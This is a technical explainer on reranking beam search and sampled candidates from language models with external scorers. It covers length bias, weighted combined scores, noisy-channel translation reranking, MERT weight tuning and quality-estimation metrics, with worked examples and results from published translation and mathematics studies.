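# Reranking beam search candidates with an external scorer

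## Beam search and the combined score

A language model can produce many different outputs for the same input, so a system built on the model must choose which one to return. Reranking means producing several outputs and then choosing among them using a second source of information. Machine translation and speech recognition systems have done this for years, and developers now also apply it to computer programs, robot plans and solutions to mathematics problems.

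The *generator* is the language model that produces the outputs, and a *candidate* is any one of those outputs, complete or unfinished. An *external scorer* is any system, other than the generator's own probabilities, that assigns a number to a candidate. It could be a second language model or a set of unit tests. A *verifier* is a scorer that estimates the probability that a candidate is correct, and a *reward model* is one that predicts human preference or task reward for a complete answer. Writers in the field do not strictly distinguish these terms. In the Carnegie Mellon University lecture *Advanced Inference Strategies*, Welleck (2025) treats "reward model", "critic", "verifier" and "value" as roughly equivalent.

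Reranking usually scores each candidate by adding its log-probability under the generator to a weighted score from the external scorer. Beam search uses the same log-probabilities to find the candidates.

### Sequence probability and beam search

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given an input x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole output y with m tokens is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

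p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ|x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

The last token is a marker that ends the sequence, and its probability is included in the product. Because a product of many small numbers is awkward to handle, practitioners add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the *log-likelihood*, log p(y|x). Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 give a product of 0.18 and a log-likelihood of about −1.71.

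No one can find the most probable output by listing them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more possible outputs of 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe, as Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, point out. Beam search, which *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) traces to work by Lowerre in 1976, is the standard approximation. It keeps a fixed number k of partial candidates, the beam, and repeats one cycle:

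1. Extend each of the k partial candidates with every token in the vocabulary.
2. Add the log-probability of the new token to the candidate's running total.
3. Rank all the extensions by their totals, keep the best k and discard the rest.

A candidate is complete once it receives the end marker. The search stops when it has enough complete candidates or reaches a length limit. It then returns the *n-best list*, which contains n complete candidates in order of score.

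A beam width of 1 gives greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. Suppose the first token is "a" with probability 0.6 or "b" with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after "a" and 0.9 after "b". Greedy decoding chooses "a" and ends with a sequence of probability 0.18. A beam of width 2 keeps both first tokens and finds the sequence with probability 0.36. At any fixed width, the best sequence can still fall out of the beam because its early tokens score poorly. *BEAR* (2026), a study of recommendation systems built on language models, documents this happening to relevant items with a high overall probability.

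According to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), beam search still works well for tasks with fairly predictable output lengths, such as translation and summarisation, but poorly for dialogue or stories.

### Why raw log-likelihood favours short outputs

Every probability is below 1, so every logarithm is negative and each added token lowers the total. A ten-token candidate's total includes eight more negative terms than a two-token candidate's.

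A good enough model might in principle make up for this by giving the end marker a tiny probability until the text is finished. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, explain why that is hard. To outscore the empty translation, a full translation needs a higher total probability than the model gives to stopping at once. In a sentence that they work through, the empty translation has a log-likelihood of −10.1, and the correct translation falls below that by its third token. The empty translation ranks 622nd at the first step, so a beam of ordinary width drops it, but a beam of 1,000 keeps it. On their Russian–English system, widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 cut the BLEU score, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human reference translation, from 24.9 to 3.7, and 37.3% of the translations came out empty.

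Stahlberg and Byrne then replaced beam search with an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the most probable output. For 51.8% of the sentences in an English–German test set, the most probable translation was empty. Exact search scored 2.1 BLEU, compared with 30.3 for a beam of 10. Beam search scored higher because its search errors kept it from finding bad translations that had the highest probability.

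Larger models can have the same problem. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model, and found that the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The rate was lower for two versions fine-tuned on complete replies to follow instructions, at 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco. They argue that even a perfectly trained model can have this problem, because the probability of a good answer is divided among many possible wordings, while the probability of a bad one may be concentrated on a few. For example, if a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, each has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If one training example in a trillion is junk from a set of ten fixed strings, each of those strings is still far more probable than any single good abstract, so the model will rank them first.

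*Length normalisation* is the common correction. In its simplest form it divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, which turns a total into an average per token. Two tokens of probability 0.3 have a total of −2.41 and ten tokens of probability 0.6 have a total of −5.11, so the raw score puts the short candidate first. The averages are −1.20 and −0.51, and the order flips. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a softer version that divides by

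(5 + |y|)^α / (5 + 1)^α

where |y| is the length and α sets the strength of the correction. An α of 0 switches it off, and values between 0.6 and 0.7 usually worked best on development data. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a similar setting, an exponent on the length with a default of 1. A third option adds a fixed reward for each word.

Plain length normalisation raised Murray and Chiang's beam of 1,000 from 3.7 to 25.3 BLEU, but it is only a partial fix. Stahlberg and Byrne found that exact search with length normalisation produced translations of about the right length but scored 36.4 BLEU on part of their test set, below the 37.0 of a beam of 10 without normalisation. Yoshida and colleagues add that some failures have a normal length, such as a "translation" that repeats the source sentence. Dividing by length doesn't correct these failures, but an external scorer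 might.

### Scoring complete candidates or partial ones

The simpler arrangement runs beam search to completion and then scores each candidate on the n-best list once. This gives the scorer complete texts, which most scorers can judge, and requires n evaluations. However, reranking cannot recover candidates that the beam has discarded. Hargreaves, Vlachos and Emerson (2021), in *Incremental Beam Manipulation for Natural Language Generation*, measured this loss with a generator that writes restaurant descriptions from structured data. At a beam width of 3, the final beam contained one of the human reference texts in only 60 of 547 cases, or 11%. A good description need not match a reference word for word, so this figure understates how often the list contained a usable description. In over half the cases, every reference had dropped out of the beam within the first six steps.

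The other arrangement lets the external score influence which partial candidates survive each step, so the scorer has to judge unfinished text. A description that has not yet mentioned the restaurant's location is not wrong, since the location may come in the next clause. Hargreaves and colleagues therefore had the generator complete each partial candidate greedily, scored the completion, and pruned the candidate if its completion scored badly. On the restaurant data, the method gained 1.93 BLEU over plain beam search and 1.04 over a reranker that acted only at the end. On a second dataset, it only matched the reranker. Applying the method at some steps also worked better than applying it at every step, because the scorer's errors can compound.

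In *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search*, Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021) used a value network, which predicts the score a finished translation will get from an unfinished version. They ranked partial candidates by a weighted sum of that prediction and the length-normalised log-likelihood. Ranking partial candidates by a guidance function alone, without the likelihood, is risky. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives constructed examples where this kind of beam search does substantially worse than a sampling method, even though the guidance function has no estimation error.

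### Beam pools and sampled pools

Candidates can also come from sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. *Best-of-n* samples n complete candidates and returns the one with the highest external score.

Beam search always returns distinct strings, whereas sampling often produces duplicates when the answer is short, and these give a reranker no new options. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) drew ten samples per question from the model Gemma 3 4B and found that 30 to 50% were duplicates for short answers to trivia questions. Beam search may also offer a reranker little choice, because its output often consists of minor variations on one sequence, according to *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2026). That paper's remedy is diverse beam search, which splits the beam into groups and penalises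 similarity between them. But in a comparison on 50 prompts in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), diverse beam search still had the least varied output of all the methods, though its quality figure was better than sampling's (−15.0 against −33.6 to −39.6, higher being better).

Sampling has its own control, the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw. Leblond and colleagues found that reranking was sensitive to the temperature. The samples were nonsensical at 1 or above and nearly all alike at 0.5 or below.

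The source of the pool also affects what log p adds to the combined score. Sampling at temperature 1 draws candidates in proportion to their probability, so the pool already reflects the generator's probabilities before scoring, and best-of-n leaves log p out of the final choice. Beam search takes its candidates from a narrow region of high-probability text, and log p ranks them within it.

### The weighted sum and its other forms

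For a candidate y and an external score s(x,y), the general rule is

S(x,y) = log p(y|x) + λ s(x,y)

and the system returns the candidate with the highest S. The weight λ is a number of zero or more. At zero the external scorer has no say, and as λ grows the ranking approaches that of the scorer alone. With length normalisation, the average log-probability takes the place of the total.

Many authors write the rule as an interpolation, (1 − a) log p + a s, with a between 0 and 1. Taking out the factor (1 − a) leaves

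(1 − a) [ log p + (a / (1 − a)) s ]

The factor in front is positive and the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change their order. The interpolation is therefore the general rule with λ = a/(1 − a). *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) rescored another system's n-best lists with an even average of the two systems' scores, which corresponds to a = 0.5, or λ = 1. Vassertail and Levy (2022), in *A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking*, tried a = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. These values are evenly spaced in a, but the corresponding values of λ run from 0.11 to 9, with most of that range in the last few steps.

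If s is itself the logarithm of a probability v, exponentiating both sides gives a product of powers:

exp S = p(y|x) × v^λ

When v is between 0 and 1, the term λv can shift the total by at most λ, but λ log v has no lower limit, so a candidate with v near zero loses however fluent it is. Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, chose a weighted sum of logarithms for that reason when they combined several checks on one candidate.

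Adding a constant c to the external score of every candidate for an input adds λc to each total, so their ranking doesn't change. The constant can differ between inputs. Hargreaves and colleagues used this when they shifted the scores within each beam to an average of zero. Changing the scale of the scores, however, can change the ranking. If a scorer's values are rescaled from 0–1 to 0–100, its influence grows a hundredfold, and λ must be divided by 100 to restore the old ranking. Length normalisation rescales the generator's score instead. For candidates of ten tokens each, it divides that score by ten, so λ must also be divided by ten. A weight from one system therefore means little in another unless both scores are on the same scales.

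In practice developers choose λ by trying values on validation data, and some translation systems automated the search. NVIDIA's *Neural Rescoring*, documentation for a speech recognition toolkit, gives a plain version with a third term for length:

final score = beam search score + alpha × rescorer score + beta × length

The toolkit sets beta to zero, finds the best alpha, fixes it, and then looks for the best beta. The outcome of such tuning tends to follow the quality of the scorer. Leblond and colleagues settled on a value weight of a = 0.5 when the target was BLEU, which depends on a reference translation that the value network never sees. When the target was a similarity between the translation and its source, which the network predicted better, the best weights were 0.9 and 0.95. (Their printed formula attaches the symbol to the likelihood, but their account of the tuning is clearly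 about the weight on the value.)

### Why combine the two signals

One justification comes from probability theory. Let v be the probability that y is correct, given x and y, and set λ = 1. Then

p(y|x) × P(correct|x,y) = P(y and correct | x)

which is the joint probability that the generator produces y and that y is correct. Dividing by P(correct|x), the same number for every candidate, gives the probability of y among the generator's correct outputs. So the rule picks the most probable output once the incorrect ones are out of the way. Yoshida and colleagues proposed searches of this form, with a classifier for whatever property the output should have, as a cure for degenerate outputs, and raters preferred the results to those of ordinary beam search.

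The argument proves less than it seems to. Someone who wants a correct answer cares about P(correct|x,y). If v were that probability, the best choice would be the candidate with the highest v, whatever its log p, so including the generator's term in the score needs a different justification.

The combined score includes the generator's log-probability, log p, because real verifiers make mistakes. If log p and the external score v are wrong about different candidates, each can correct the other. A low log p penalizes a bizarre text that the verifier has overrated, and a low v does the same to a fluent text that contains a false claim. Vassertail and Levy offer modest support for this. They trained a reranker to predict BLEU and found that mixing its score with the generator's average log-probability beat the reranker alone on all four language pairs, by 0.04 to 0.18 BLEU.

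Combining the generator's likelihood with an external score helps only if both are informative and their errors differ. Ramesh and Huang tested the generator's length-normalised likelihood as a way to select programs. On 150 competitive programming problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the generator, the most probable of eight programs passed 46.3% of the hidden tests on average, compared with 48.1% for the first sample. A signal that weak should get a small weight or none. They also warn that a language model acting as judge misses some of the same errors as the model it checks, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it appears.

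### A worked example with three candidates

The table compares three candidates of equal length, so length normalisation plays no part. The external score is s = log v, where v comes from a verifier. The last four columns give S for four weights.

| Candidate | log p | v | log v | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 0.20 | −1.609 | **−4.80** | −5.61 | −12.05 | −36.19 |
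| B | −5 | 0.70 | −0.357 | −5.18 | **−5.36** | **−6.78** | −12.13 |
| C | −9 | 0.95 | −0.051 | −9.03 | −9.05 | −9.26 | **−10.03** |

A and B tie where their totals are equal:

−4 − 1.609λ = −5 − 0.357λ, so λ = 1 / (1.609 − 0.357) ≈ 0.80

B and C tie where

−5 − 0.357λ = −9 − 0.051λ, so λ = 4 / (0.3567 − 0.0513) ≈ 13.1

A therefore ranks first for any weight below about 0.80, B from there to about 13.1, and C above that. (A and C tie at about 3.2, but B scores higher than both there.) The weight at which two candidates tie is the gap in their log p divided by the opposite gap in their log v. C ranks first only at large weights because its log p is 4 lower than B's and its log v is only 0.31 higher.

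At λ = 1 the joint probabilities are 0.0037 for A, 0.0047 for B and 0.0001 for C, so B ranks first. Ranking by the verifier alone returns C, which has a higher v than B (0.95 compared with 0.70) but is about 55 times less probable (e⁴ ≈ 55). C is the right answer to return if the verifier's scores are exact, but B is safer if the verifier also gives scores like 0.95 to strange texts unlike anything in its training data. We can't tell which is true from these scores alone, so λ has to be chosen using data with known answers.

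### The oracle score and over-optimisation

Whatever the weight, a reranker can only return a candidate from its pool. Its ceiling is therefore the *oracle score*, the result a system would get by always choosing the truly best candidate in the pool. If B is the only correct candidate of the three, the oracle gets this input right, and so does every λ between 0.80 and 13.1. If none of them is correct, no weight helps. On Romanian–English translation with five beam candidates per sentence, Vassertail and Levy report 33.48 BLEU for selection by average log-probability, 34.06 for their mixture and 37.50 for the oracle. The mixture captured about a seventh of the gain available in the candidate lists.

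Adding candidates to a pool never lowers the oracle score, but it can lower the score of an actual reranker, because a larger pool also contains more candidates that the external scorer overrates. *Over-optimisation* occurs when the external score keeps being raised after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. Leblond and colleagues saw this when they gave their search more computation. With the poorer value networks, translation quality soon stopped improving and then declined. Their measure of similarity to the source sentence also gave higher scores to word-for-word translations, which helped at first but made the translations less natural with enough search.

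## Translation with a reverse model and a language model

From about 2016 to 2021, several leading machine translation systems chose among their beam search candidates with two extra models, a method called noisy-channel reranking. A reverse model, which translates in the opposite direction, estimates the probability of the source sentence x given a candidate y. A language model of the target language estimates the probability of y without reference to x. Metrics trained on human judgements later took over much of the method's role in translation, but a 2025 project applied the same idea to mathematics.

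### From Bayes' rule to a weighted sum

Bayes' rule relates the two directions of translation:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Every candidate translation y of a source sentence x shares the same p(x), so ranking by p(y|x) is the same as ranking by p(x|y) p(y). This is called the noisy channel approach, a name from communication theory. If x is German and y is English, the approach treats the German sentence as an English message that a noisy channel has garbled. The best translation is an English sentence that is plausible on its own and likely to have produced the German one. Statistical translation systems used this factorization long before neural ones did.

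The split also makes more training data usable. A model of p(y) can be trained on text in one language, which is far more plentiful than the pairs of translated sentences needed to train a model of p(y|x) or p(x|y). In *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019) trained their English language model on 193 million sentences of news.

Rerankers usually keep the generator's own score and give the other two terms weights:

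S(x,y) = log p(y|x) + λ₁ log p(x|y) + λ₂ log p(y)

If all three models were exact and the two extra terms had equal weight λ, adding them would not change the generator's ranking of the candidates. By Bayes' rule, log p(x|y) + log p(y) equals log p(y|x) plus a constant, so the full score would be (1 + λ) log p(y|x) plus a constant. With equal weights, any gain must therefore come from differences in the models' errors, which are likely because the models are trained on different data or in different translation directions.

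### Explaining away

The generator predicts each word from the source and the words already written. Sometimes the words already written make the next one nearly certain, so the source has little effect on the prediction. This is called *explaining away*. A fluent continuation that contradicts the source can then still have a high log p(y|x).

Suppose the source is "Der Arzt trank kalten Tee" (the doctor drank cold tea) and two candidates differ in one word. The table gives invented probabilities for the part where they differ.

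| Candidate | Generator | Language model | Reverse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor drank hot tea | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.01 |
| The doctor drank cold tea | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.60 |

The generator scores the wrong candidate, "hot tea", higher by ln(0.50/0.40) ≈ 0.22. Adding the language model with a weight of 1 increases this lead to 1.61, because "hot tea" is the more common phrase. But the reverse model gives the source word "kalten" a very low probability given "hot tea". Its term favours "cold tea" by ln(0.60/0.01) ≈ 4.09, so "cold tea" leads by 2.48 when all three terms are combined. The reverse model also penalises a candidate that leaves out part of the source, since it must predict every source word from the candidate alone.

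### Early results with neural models

Li and Jurafsky (2016), in *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation*, reached a similar reranker by another route. Their starting point was a problem in chatbots, where a reply such as "I don't know" is probable after almost any message. Subtracting λ log p(y) from the generator's score penalises replies of that kind, and Bayes' rule turns the result into a mixture of the two directions:

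log p(y|x) − λ log p(y) = (1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y) + constant

For translation, the reranking score also included a separately trained language model and a length term, each with its own weight. On English–German, the best generator alone scored 20.5 BLEU. Adding the length term raised this to 20.9, then the reverse model raised it to 21.8 and the language model to 22.1. On English–French, the same additions raised the score from 33.4 to 34.3, 35.2 and 35.7.

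Li and Jurafsky used a beam of 200 and kept every candidate that ended during the search, which left an average of 2,500 finished candidates per sentence on the English–German development set. Most of these differed only in punctuation or a word ending, so they changed the search to give each partial candidate's second-best continuation a small penalty, its third-best a larger one, and so on. This kept the descendants of one strong prefix from filling the beam. Reranking the more varied lists brought the scores to 22.6 and 36.3.

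### What each model adds

Yee and colleagues repeated the experiment with much stronger models. Their reverse model was an ordinary translation model with the languages swapped. They reranked German–English candidate lists of different lengths on the news2016 test set and got the following BLEU scores.

| Score used for ranking | 5 candidates | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 39.1 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 39.2 |
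| Generator + reverse model | 39.7 | 40.0 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Generator + language model | 40.0 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Generator + right-to-left model + language model | 40.4 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 41.8 |
| Generator + reverse model + language model | 40.8 | 41.5 | 42.8 | 43.2 |

(The right-to-left model also estimates p(y|x), but it writes the translation from the last word to the first. It was a popular choice for reranking at the time.)

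Longer candidate lists don't help the generator alone, since its top-scoring candidate hardly changes as the beam widens, but they improve the full combination of generator, reverse model and language model by 2.4 BLEU. With 100 candidates, the reverse model alone adds 1.3 BLEU and the language model alone adds 1.5, but together they add 4.0, well over the sum of their separate gains. Yee and colleagues attribute this to explaining away. A language model rewards fluent text whether or not it is faithful, and the reverse model removes the unfaithful candidates.

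They also used news2016 to choose settings, so news2017, which they kept for testing, gives cleaner evidence. The pattern held there. With 50 candidates, the generator scored 34.5 BLEU, adding the reverse model alone raised that to 35.1, adding the language model alone raised it to 36.0, and the full combination reached 37.7. The gains were smaller in other directions, at 2.1 BLEU for English–German and 1.2 for Chinese–English. On English–German, adding the reverse model without the language model lowered the score slightly, from 28.4 to 28.3.

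The same team also tried the combination during beam search, scoring partial candidates at every step. At each step the generator proposed ten continuations for each of five partial candidates, and the reverse model scored all fifty. The score was

(1/t) log p(y|x) + (λ/s) [log p(x|y) + log p(y)]

where t is the number of target tokens so far and s is the length of the source. The division matters because the terms grow at different rates. The reverse model scores the entire source at every step, so its log-probability covers s tokens from the start. The generator's covers only t, which begins at 1. Suppose the source has 20 tokens at an average of −1 each under the reverse model, and the generator's average is −0.5 per token. After two target tokens the raw totals are −20 and −1. After twenty they are −20 and −10. A fixed weight would mean something different at every step, and dividing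 by length keeps the balance roughly steady. Without the division the score on news2016 fell from 41.0 to 40.0. For reranking they left it out, since finished candidates for one sentence have similar lengths.

Searching with the combined score reached 41.0 BLEU, well below the 42.8 from reranking 50 finished candidates, although the search could in principle find translations that no n-best list contains. The two set-ups used slightly different vocabularies, but their generators were about equally good, at 39.0 and 39.3. Yee and colleagues suggest that the reverse model needs most of the translation before it can score it well. When they cut candidates short before scoring them, the reverse model's performance fell more than that of the other scorers. Reranking also takes far less computation. For a translation of 25 tokens, the search runs the reverse model 1,250 times, compared with 50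 for reranking.

### The competition systems of 2019 and 2021

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition in which teams translate the same news texts. Ng, Yee and colleagues (2019), in *Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission*, reranked lists of 50 candidates from ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. The team competed in both directions of each language pair, so the generator for one direction could also serve as the reverse model for the other. On the previous year's test set, reranking added 1.4 BLEU for English–German, 1.5 for German–English, 0.9 for English–Russian and 1.2 for Russian–English. The gain was smallest into Russian, where the language model was weakest because the team had much less Russian text. Human judges ranked the entry first in all four directions, but they rated the whole system, not the reranking step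 alone.

Reranking gains were smaller two years later in *Facebook AI's WMT21 News Translation Task Submission* (Tran, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021), which covered 14 directions with a large multilingual ensemble. Reranking added an average of 0.5 BLEU into English and 0.2 out of English. The largest gain was 1.0, for Hausa–English, while German–English fell by 0.1. Converting punctuation to each language's conventions raised the average out of English by 1.7, though Tran and colleagues suspect that this improved only the BLEU score.

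*NVIDIA NeMo's Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Subramanian, Hrinchuk and colleagues, 2021) describes the third entry, which reranked 15 candidates. English–German translation improved by 0.1 to 1.6 BLEU on all four test sets. German–English improved on three but fell from 43.3 to 42.8 on the 2019 set.

One likely reason for the smaller gains is that the generators had already learned from the language model's data. In back-translation, a reverse system translates target-language text to make artificial sentence pairs for training the generator. Tran and colleagues trained most of their language models on the same text they back-translated, so those models provided less new information. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2019 entry also used back-translation and still gained about 1 to 1.5 BLEU.

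The candidate lists still contained better translations than the ones selected. For English–Russian, Subramanian and colleagues report an oracle score of 39.9 with just four beam candidates, compared with 35.7 for their best system on the same test set.

### Finding the weights

Both Facebook teams set their weights by random search. They drew random values for λ₁, λ₂ and a length penalty, reranked a validation set with them, and kept the values that gave the highest BLEU. Tran and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with each value between 0 and 2. The trials take little compute because the three models score every candidate once, and each trial only adds up the stored scores with new weights. Random search may miss the best setting, but it is unlikely to miss a large region of good ones. If 1% of the possible settings are close to the best, the chance that 1,000 independent draws all miss them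 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

The reverse model and the language model may be able to share a single weight. Yee and colleagues found that a shared weight was as accurate as separate weights and easier to tune. Subramanian and colleagues also used one weight and found that values of 0.5 to 0.7 worked well. When they added the language model during beam search, with no reverse model, the best weight was only 0.05 to 0.1. The two settings also differ in other ways, but the contrast is consistent with the idea that a language model can safely have a large weight only when it is used with a reverse model.

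*Minimum error rate training*, or MERT, is more systematic. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced it for statistical systems, and Li and Jurafsky used it for their reranker. It relies on each candidate's total, log p + λs, being a straight line in λ, with intercept log p and slope s. At any λ the system returns the candidate whose line is highest, so its choice changes only where two lines cross at the top.

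The earlier example with candidates A, B and C has two such crossings, at about 0.80 and 13.1. Suppose a second sentence has candidates D, with log p = −3 and s = −1.2, and E, with log p = −6 and s = −0.2. Their lines cross where

−3 − 1.2λ = −6 − 0.2λ, so λ = 3

The three crossings divide the possible weights into four intervals. If each candidate's errors are counted against a reference translation, those counts give the total number of errors for each interval.

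| λ | First sentence | Second sentence | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | A (4 errors) | D (1 error) | 5 |
| 0.80 to 3 | B (1 error) | D (1 error) | **2** |
| 3 to 13.1 | B (1 error) | E (2 errors) | 3 |
| Above 13.1 | C (3 errors) | E (2 errors) | 5 |

MERT picks the interval with the fewest errors and returns a value inside it, such as 1.9. Trying only the weights 0, 5, 10 and 15 would have missed that interval. Gradient-based methods don't work either, because the number of errors is constant within each interval and jumps at the crossings. The procedure is the same for BLEU, since BLEU is computed from counts of matching phrases summed over the whole test set, and only one sentence's counts change at a typical crossing.

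With several weights, MERT adjusts one at a time while holding the rest fixed, or searches along one direction in weight space. Each search is exact, but the sequence can stop at a local optimum. *Optimal Search for Minimum Error Rate Training* (2011) gives an algorithm that finds the best combination of weights for a fixed set of n-best lists. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of sentences, so larger tuning sets need approximations.

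### The weights depend on the metric

Both procedures find the weights that score best on some metric, and a different metric can lead to a different system. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) showed this by changing only the reference translations used to compute BLEU. Standard references tend to follow the wording of the source closely, so BLEU rewards literal translations. Linguists wrote the alternative references by paraphrasing the standard ones as heavily as they could.

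The team rebuilt the 2019 Facebook system for English–German with a larger reranker. It had 11 forward translation models, 10 reverse models and 2 language models, and MERT set all the weights. Reranking tuned on standard references raised ordinary BLEU on the test set from 43.6 to 45.0. A second system, tuned on paraphrased references, fell from 41.1 to 39.8 on the same measure, so anyone who looked only at ordinary BLEU would have rejected it.

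Professional linguists rated 1,000 sentences from each system on a six-point scale, and the second system averaged 4.72 compared with 4.27 for the first. When comparing fluency, they chose the second system's output 63.8% of the time and the first's 27.2%. The first system translated "Tomorrow's a different beast" word for word, keeping the reference to an animal, while the second produced German for "tomorrow everything is different".

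The human ratings don't isolate the effect of the weights, because the first system reranked an ensemble's candidates and the second reranked a single model's. The second system's weights also didn't carry over well to new text. Reranking raised BLEU against paraphrased references from 13.8 to 14.7 on the sentences used for tuning, but only from 13.6 to 13.7 on the test set. Some of the gain on the tuning sentences was probably overfitting, since the system had 23 models to weigh and 1,500 sentences to tune on.

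### A reverse model for general text

Building a reverse model for translation is simple, since developers can swap the two languages and train again. For other tasks it takes more work, because ordinary language models predict text only from left to right. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained language models with 2 and 7 billion parameters in the opposite direction, on 435 billion tokens. Given a finished answer, LEDOM predicts the question that came before it, from the question's last token back to its first. The product of these probabilities is p(x|y). The score for reranking is

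p(y|x)^(1−λ) × p(x|y)^λ

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5 it ranks candidates by the plain product p(x|y) p(y|x), a rule that researchers have also applied to computer programs.

The logarithm of this score is the mixture that Li and Jurafsky derived in 2016, so it equals log p(y|x) − λ log p(y) plus a constant. Yin and colleagues call it noisy-channel scoring, but it treats p(y) differently from the translation formula of Yee and colleagues. That formula adds λ log p(y), which offsets the reverse model's penalty on probable text. LEDOM's formula keeps the penalty, so it lowers the scores of generic answers that would be probable after many different questions.

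Yin and colleagues fine-tuned LEDOM on mathematical reasoning and used it to choose among 64 sampled solutions from each of three specialised mathematics models. Each cell in the table shows the percentage accuracy of greedy decoding, followed by the percentage accuracy after reranking.

| Generator | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH-500 (competition problems) | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
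| DeepSeekMath-7B | 81.8 → 84.1 | 42.0 → 43.6 | 12.5 → 27.5 | 10.0 → 13.3 |
| OpenMath2-8B | 89.8 → 91.0 | 64.0 → 65.0 | 40.0 → 40.0 | 10.0 → 16.7 |
| QwenMath-7B | 95.6 → 96.1 | 78.0 → 80.8 | 55.0 → 57.5 | 16.7 → 23.3 |

The gains on the two larger sets are consistent but small, between 0.5 and 2.8 points. The most striking figures are for the American competition papers AMC and AIME, which have few questions. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the rise from 16.7% to 23.3% is only two more correct answers. With OpenMath2, using LEDOM to prune partial solutions during beam search did slightly better than reranking on every set except AIME, where it scored 6.7%, below the 10.0% of greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues attribute the low AIME score to early pruning of good partial solutions, which is plausible, but the difference from greedy decoding is only one problem.

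Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version of LEDOM solved only 1.74% of GSM8K problems, compared with 16.83% for a left-to-right model trained on the same data. Its scores could still help rank other models' solutions, because recovering a question from its solution is a different task from answering the question.

The paper also offers a proof that the score penalises invented reasoning, but the proof assumes most of its conclusion. It assumes that a wrong answer has about the same p(y|x) as a right one but a lower p(x|y), and concludes that the wrong answer ranks lower. Experiments would have to show whether wrong answers usually do have a lower p(x|y), and the paper's direct evidence is a set of worked cases. The accuracy tests compare reranking only with greedy decoding and with a random choice among the samples. Without a comparison against ranking by p(y|x) alone, they can't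 show how much of the gain comes from the reverse model. They also don't compare reranking with a verifier trained on labelled solutions, which LEDOM does not need.

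## Translation with a learned quality metric

A learned quality metric is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, whereas reverse models and language models are trained on text alone. It can serve as the external scorer, and some tests with human raters have found that reranking with it improves translations. But researchers often evaluate the chosen translations with the same metric or a similar one, which overstates the gain.

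### Metrics trained on human ratings

To build a metric, developers collect translations that people have rated and train a network to predict the ratings. Some ratings are a single score for the whole translation. Others follow Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which an annotator marks each error and its severity, and a formula converts the marks into a score.

A *reference-based* metric compares the candidate with a human translation. A *quality-estimation* (QE) metric needs only the source and the candidate, so it can rerank translations of new text, for which no human translation exists. COMET, a widely used reference-based metric, has a QE version called COMET-QE. Unlike BLEU, learned metrics can give a high score to a correct translation that is worded differently from the reference, and they usually agree better with human ratings. They also have weaknesses that BLEU lacks.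 For example, a QE metric can give a high score to fluent text in the wrong language, as Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*.

### Fixed and tuned reranking

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas et al., 2022) compared two ways of using QE metrics. *Fixed reranking* returns the candidate that scores highest on a single metric. It ignores log p, which is equivalent to letting λ go to infinity in the general rule. *Tuned reranking* uses a weighted sum of log p and several external scores, like the one that combined the generator with a reverse model and a language model.

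The external scores came from four quality estimation (QE) metrics: COMET-QE, MBART-QE, OpenKiwi and TransQuest. The team set the weights with minimum error rate training (MERT) to maximise a reference-based metric on validation data, so the system needs references only during tuning.

They tested the methods on two sizes of generator. The large one was a single model from Facebook's 2019 competition entry, and the small one was trained on a little over 200,000 sentence pairs. Each produced up to 200 candidates per sentence. The small generator used beam search, and the large one used nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold, here 0.6. With unrestricted sampling, most of the reranked translations scored well below those of an ordinary beam search of width 5.

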